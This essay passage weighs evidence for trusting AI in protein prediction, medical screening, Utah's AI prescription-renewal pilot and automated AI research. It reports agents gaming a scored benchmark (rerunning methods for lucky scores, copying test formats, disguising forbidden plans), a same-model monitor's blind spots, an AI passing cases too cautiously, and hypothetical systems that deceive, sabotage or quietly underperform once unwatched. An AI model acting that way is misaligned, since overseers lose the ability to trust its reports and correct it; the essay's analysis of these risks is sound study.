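A high confidence score does not guarantee that a prediction is accurate. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with the raw experimental data for about a hundred protein crystals. Most high-confidence predictions fitted well, but roughly one in ten had errors large enough to make the affected part useless for detailed work such as drug design. Some predictions also put whole sections of a protein at the wrong angle to each other. The researchers recommended treating predictions as very good hypotheses.

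Some of these mismatches occur because many proteins change shape when a drug or a metal atom binds to them, and a few switch between two quite different folds. AlphaFold2 works only from the sequence, so it usually predicts one shape, often with high confidence. Its confidence score estimates how well the prediction would match a typical experiment, but a drug designer wants to know the protein's shape in a particular cell with a particular molecule attached. An expert on that protein would know to ask about the difference, but a layperson who saw a score of 95 probably wouldn't.

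### Medicine, checked by trials

Doctors rarely find out whether one piece of advice was right, but a trial can show whether a kind of advice is right on average. A good recent example is a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. For half of the women, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is normal in Europe. For the other half, an AI program first rated the risk of cancer, then two radiologists read the X-rays with the highest ratings and one read the rest.

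In results published in 2025, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group. Finding more cancers is a benefit only if those cancers mattered, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear result, many of which the screening had missed. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI group did no worse, and it showed that it did not.

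The researchers in this trial only had to count cancers, not explain the program's risk ratings. Hinton's black-box surgeon would need the same kind of evidence, a count of outcomes. The trial doesn't show that the program could work alone, since at least one radiologist read every X-ray. It will take many more years to establish whether finding the extra cancers early reduces deaths.

Patient outcomes were less informative in a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, which the clinic company Penda Health ran with OpenAI. Some clinicians had an AI program that read their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. But a similar share of patients in each group later said they felt no better. Most people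 who visit a clinic recover anyway, so it would take a very large study to detect the effect of a few better decisions. Until one is done, the evidence for the program is the reviewers' judgment that clinicians made fewer errors with it.

Using AI may also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths. Doctors working there without the AI found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres adopted it. The study was not randomised, so the drop may have come from busier doctors or different patients. If the effect is real, Lange was too hopeful that experts would keep their skills by staying alert for exceptions.

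### What a credential for a machine amounts to

Patients can't wait for a trial of every AI system they meet, so they would look for something like a doctor's certificate. AI systems have been passing medical exams since about 2023. Doctors' exam scores predict which patients survive, but similar scores for a chatbot can be a poor guide to how well it helps its users. In a randomised study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three chatbots given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those chatbots named one in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

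Users left out symptoms and misread the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots were 2024 models. Newer ones may be better at asking for a missing symptom, but an exam that supplies all the facts wouldn't measure that improvement.

Regulators provide another kind of credential. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Most makers showed that their device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a trial that follows what happens to patients. Clearance therefore gives a hospital useful evidence that a device does a defined task about as well as one regulators have already accepted, but the Swedish trial provides much better evidence.

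Utah has gone further and allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions, a task that state and federal law technically reserve for licensed people. In a pilot that started around the beginning of 2026, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It questions the patient, checks the prescription history, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment and handling controlled substances. Utah waived its legal requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

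One of several substitutes for a medical licence is the company's report that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system reached the same diagnosis as the doctors in only four out of five cases, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports, so plans can evidently match when diagnoses do not. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. A co-founder of the company told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but measuring its agreement with doctors can't show that it is safer than they are.

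Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Liability was the most effective protection in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's experiments, so the insurance may matter more to patients than the agreement figures. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when a prescribing error injures someone.

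The main safeguard is that doctors review the system's first cases before it works alone. Becker's Hospital Review gives the number as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello's commentary, gives it as the first 250 patients. Spread over some 190 drugs, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Even if doctors reviewed 250 prescriptions in a class and found no dangerous renewals, the true rate for that class could still be as high as about 1.2%.

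Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. Doctors reviewed every case, with these results for every 1,000 requests:

| What the system did | Requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed in about 655, wanted more information in about 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Agreed in about 193, found it too cautious in about 87 |

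So about 65 in every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a doctor was not yet ready to approve. The state's office has said that no one had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months or so, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It also says outside specialists found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system, but it thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

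The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and based their judgments on information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a patient about dizziness, the doctor might not know to ask. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review and that the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors in the loop, after the May results.

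Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and asked in April for a suspension. The board wrote that renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects and new drug interactions. Mello worries that after approval, a company can change its product without the scrutiny the first version received. A doctor's licence has a similar weakness because doctors change too, but they don't change overnight or all in the same way. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a proper licensing scheme for AI.

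### Research on AI, with and without a score

Two studies from summer 2026 tested how well AI systems do AI research, one with results that a program could score and the other with results that only experts could judge.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and following harmful instructions. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to retrain the model, carry it out in about half an hour on a single chip, and receive a score from several public tests. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

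The researchers then ran a test that the agents had never seen, and in all ten cases the agents' leading method beat the untreated model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than ideas from 28 human researchers with AI safety experience, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers concede that this comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

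In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had all of Anthropic's own alignment training.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In the others, it had copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the model does not classify as cheating.

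In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no built-in score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and more for experiments, to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rated them 2 and 1 out of 6.

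The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken equipment, although nearly every collaborator surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But they showed poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both tried promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets, abandoned them after weak first results, and ended up with papers about what doesn't work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called a central inference "a huge leap", since a few failed signals do not show that no signal exists. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was later tried on one of the same questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

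Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. Both reviews were emphatic enough that these biases probably didn't change the verdict. The agents used models that their makers have since replaced, so the result may already be an outdated measure of ability.

The agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' self-review never accepted a draft. This might suggest that AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, which would support Christiano. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

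The two studies differ mostly in how the researchers could tell good work from bad. Chen and his co-authors had tests, including a hidden one. Kirgis and his co-authors had experts who had spent months on the same question and knew more about it than the agents. Experts would lose that advantage with a superhuman system.

### Safety claims whose test comes too late

A company might claim that its next system will not deceive its users or sabotage its developers' work, even when nobody is watching. Like a prediction of the 2130 eclipse, this claim may be impossible to check in advance. A wrong eclipse prediction harms nobody, but people might discover that the safety claim was wrong through the damage the system does.

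The ten behaviours that Chen and colleagues studied already had tests. They point out that some failures have none, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to get attention. Other failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system does something disastrous in one of every 10,000 tasks, and that each task takes three days. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster. With a hundred running at a time, this would take nearly two and a half years, and the company would have replaced the system long before then. Chen and his co-authors fear that safety research will progress more slowly than capabilities research because it gets slower feedback.

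A company or state can release a system gradually, as Utah says it is doing, and learn from small failures before they become large ones. This works for errors that happen at every scale, such as a missed drug interaction. It works less well for a system that would misbehave only once it had more power than the pilot gave it. Good conduct in the early phases would then be poor evidence of how the system would behave later, like the record of a surgeon who is careful only when a pathologist will review the case.

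Testers could also search for failures instead of waiting for them. KataGo's flaw might have gone unnoticed for years in ordinary play, but a program trained to find it did so with a fraction of KataGo's computing. A search that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a system has no flaws, since KataGo's repaired successors lost to newly trained attackers. Failures are also harder to recognise outside games, where testers might have to notice, for example, that a system was quietly doing worse research than it could.
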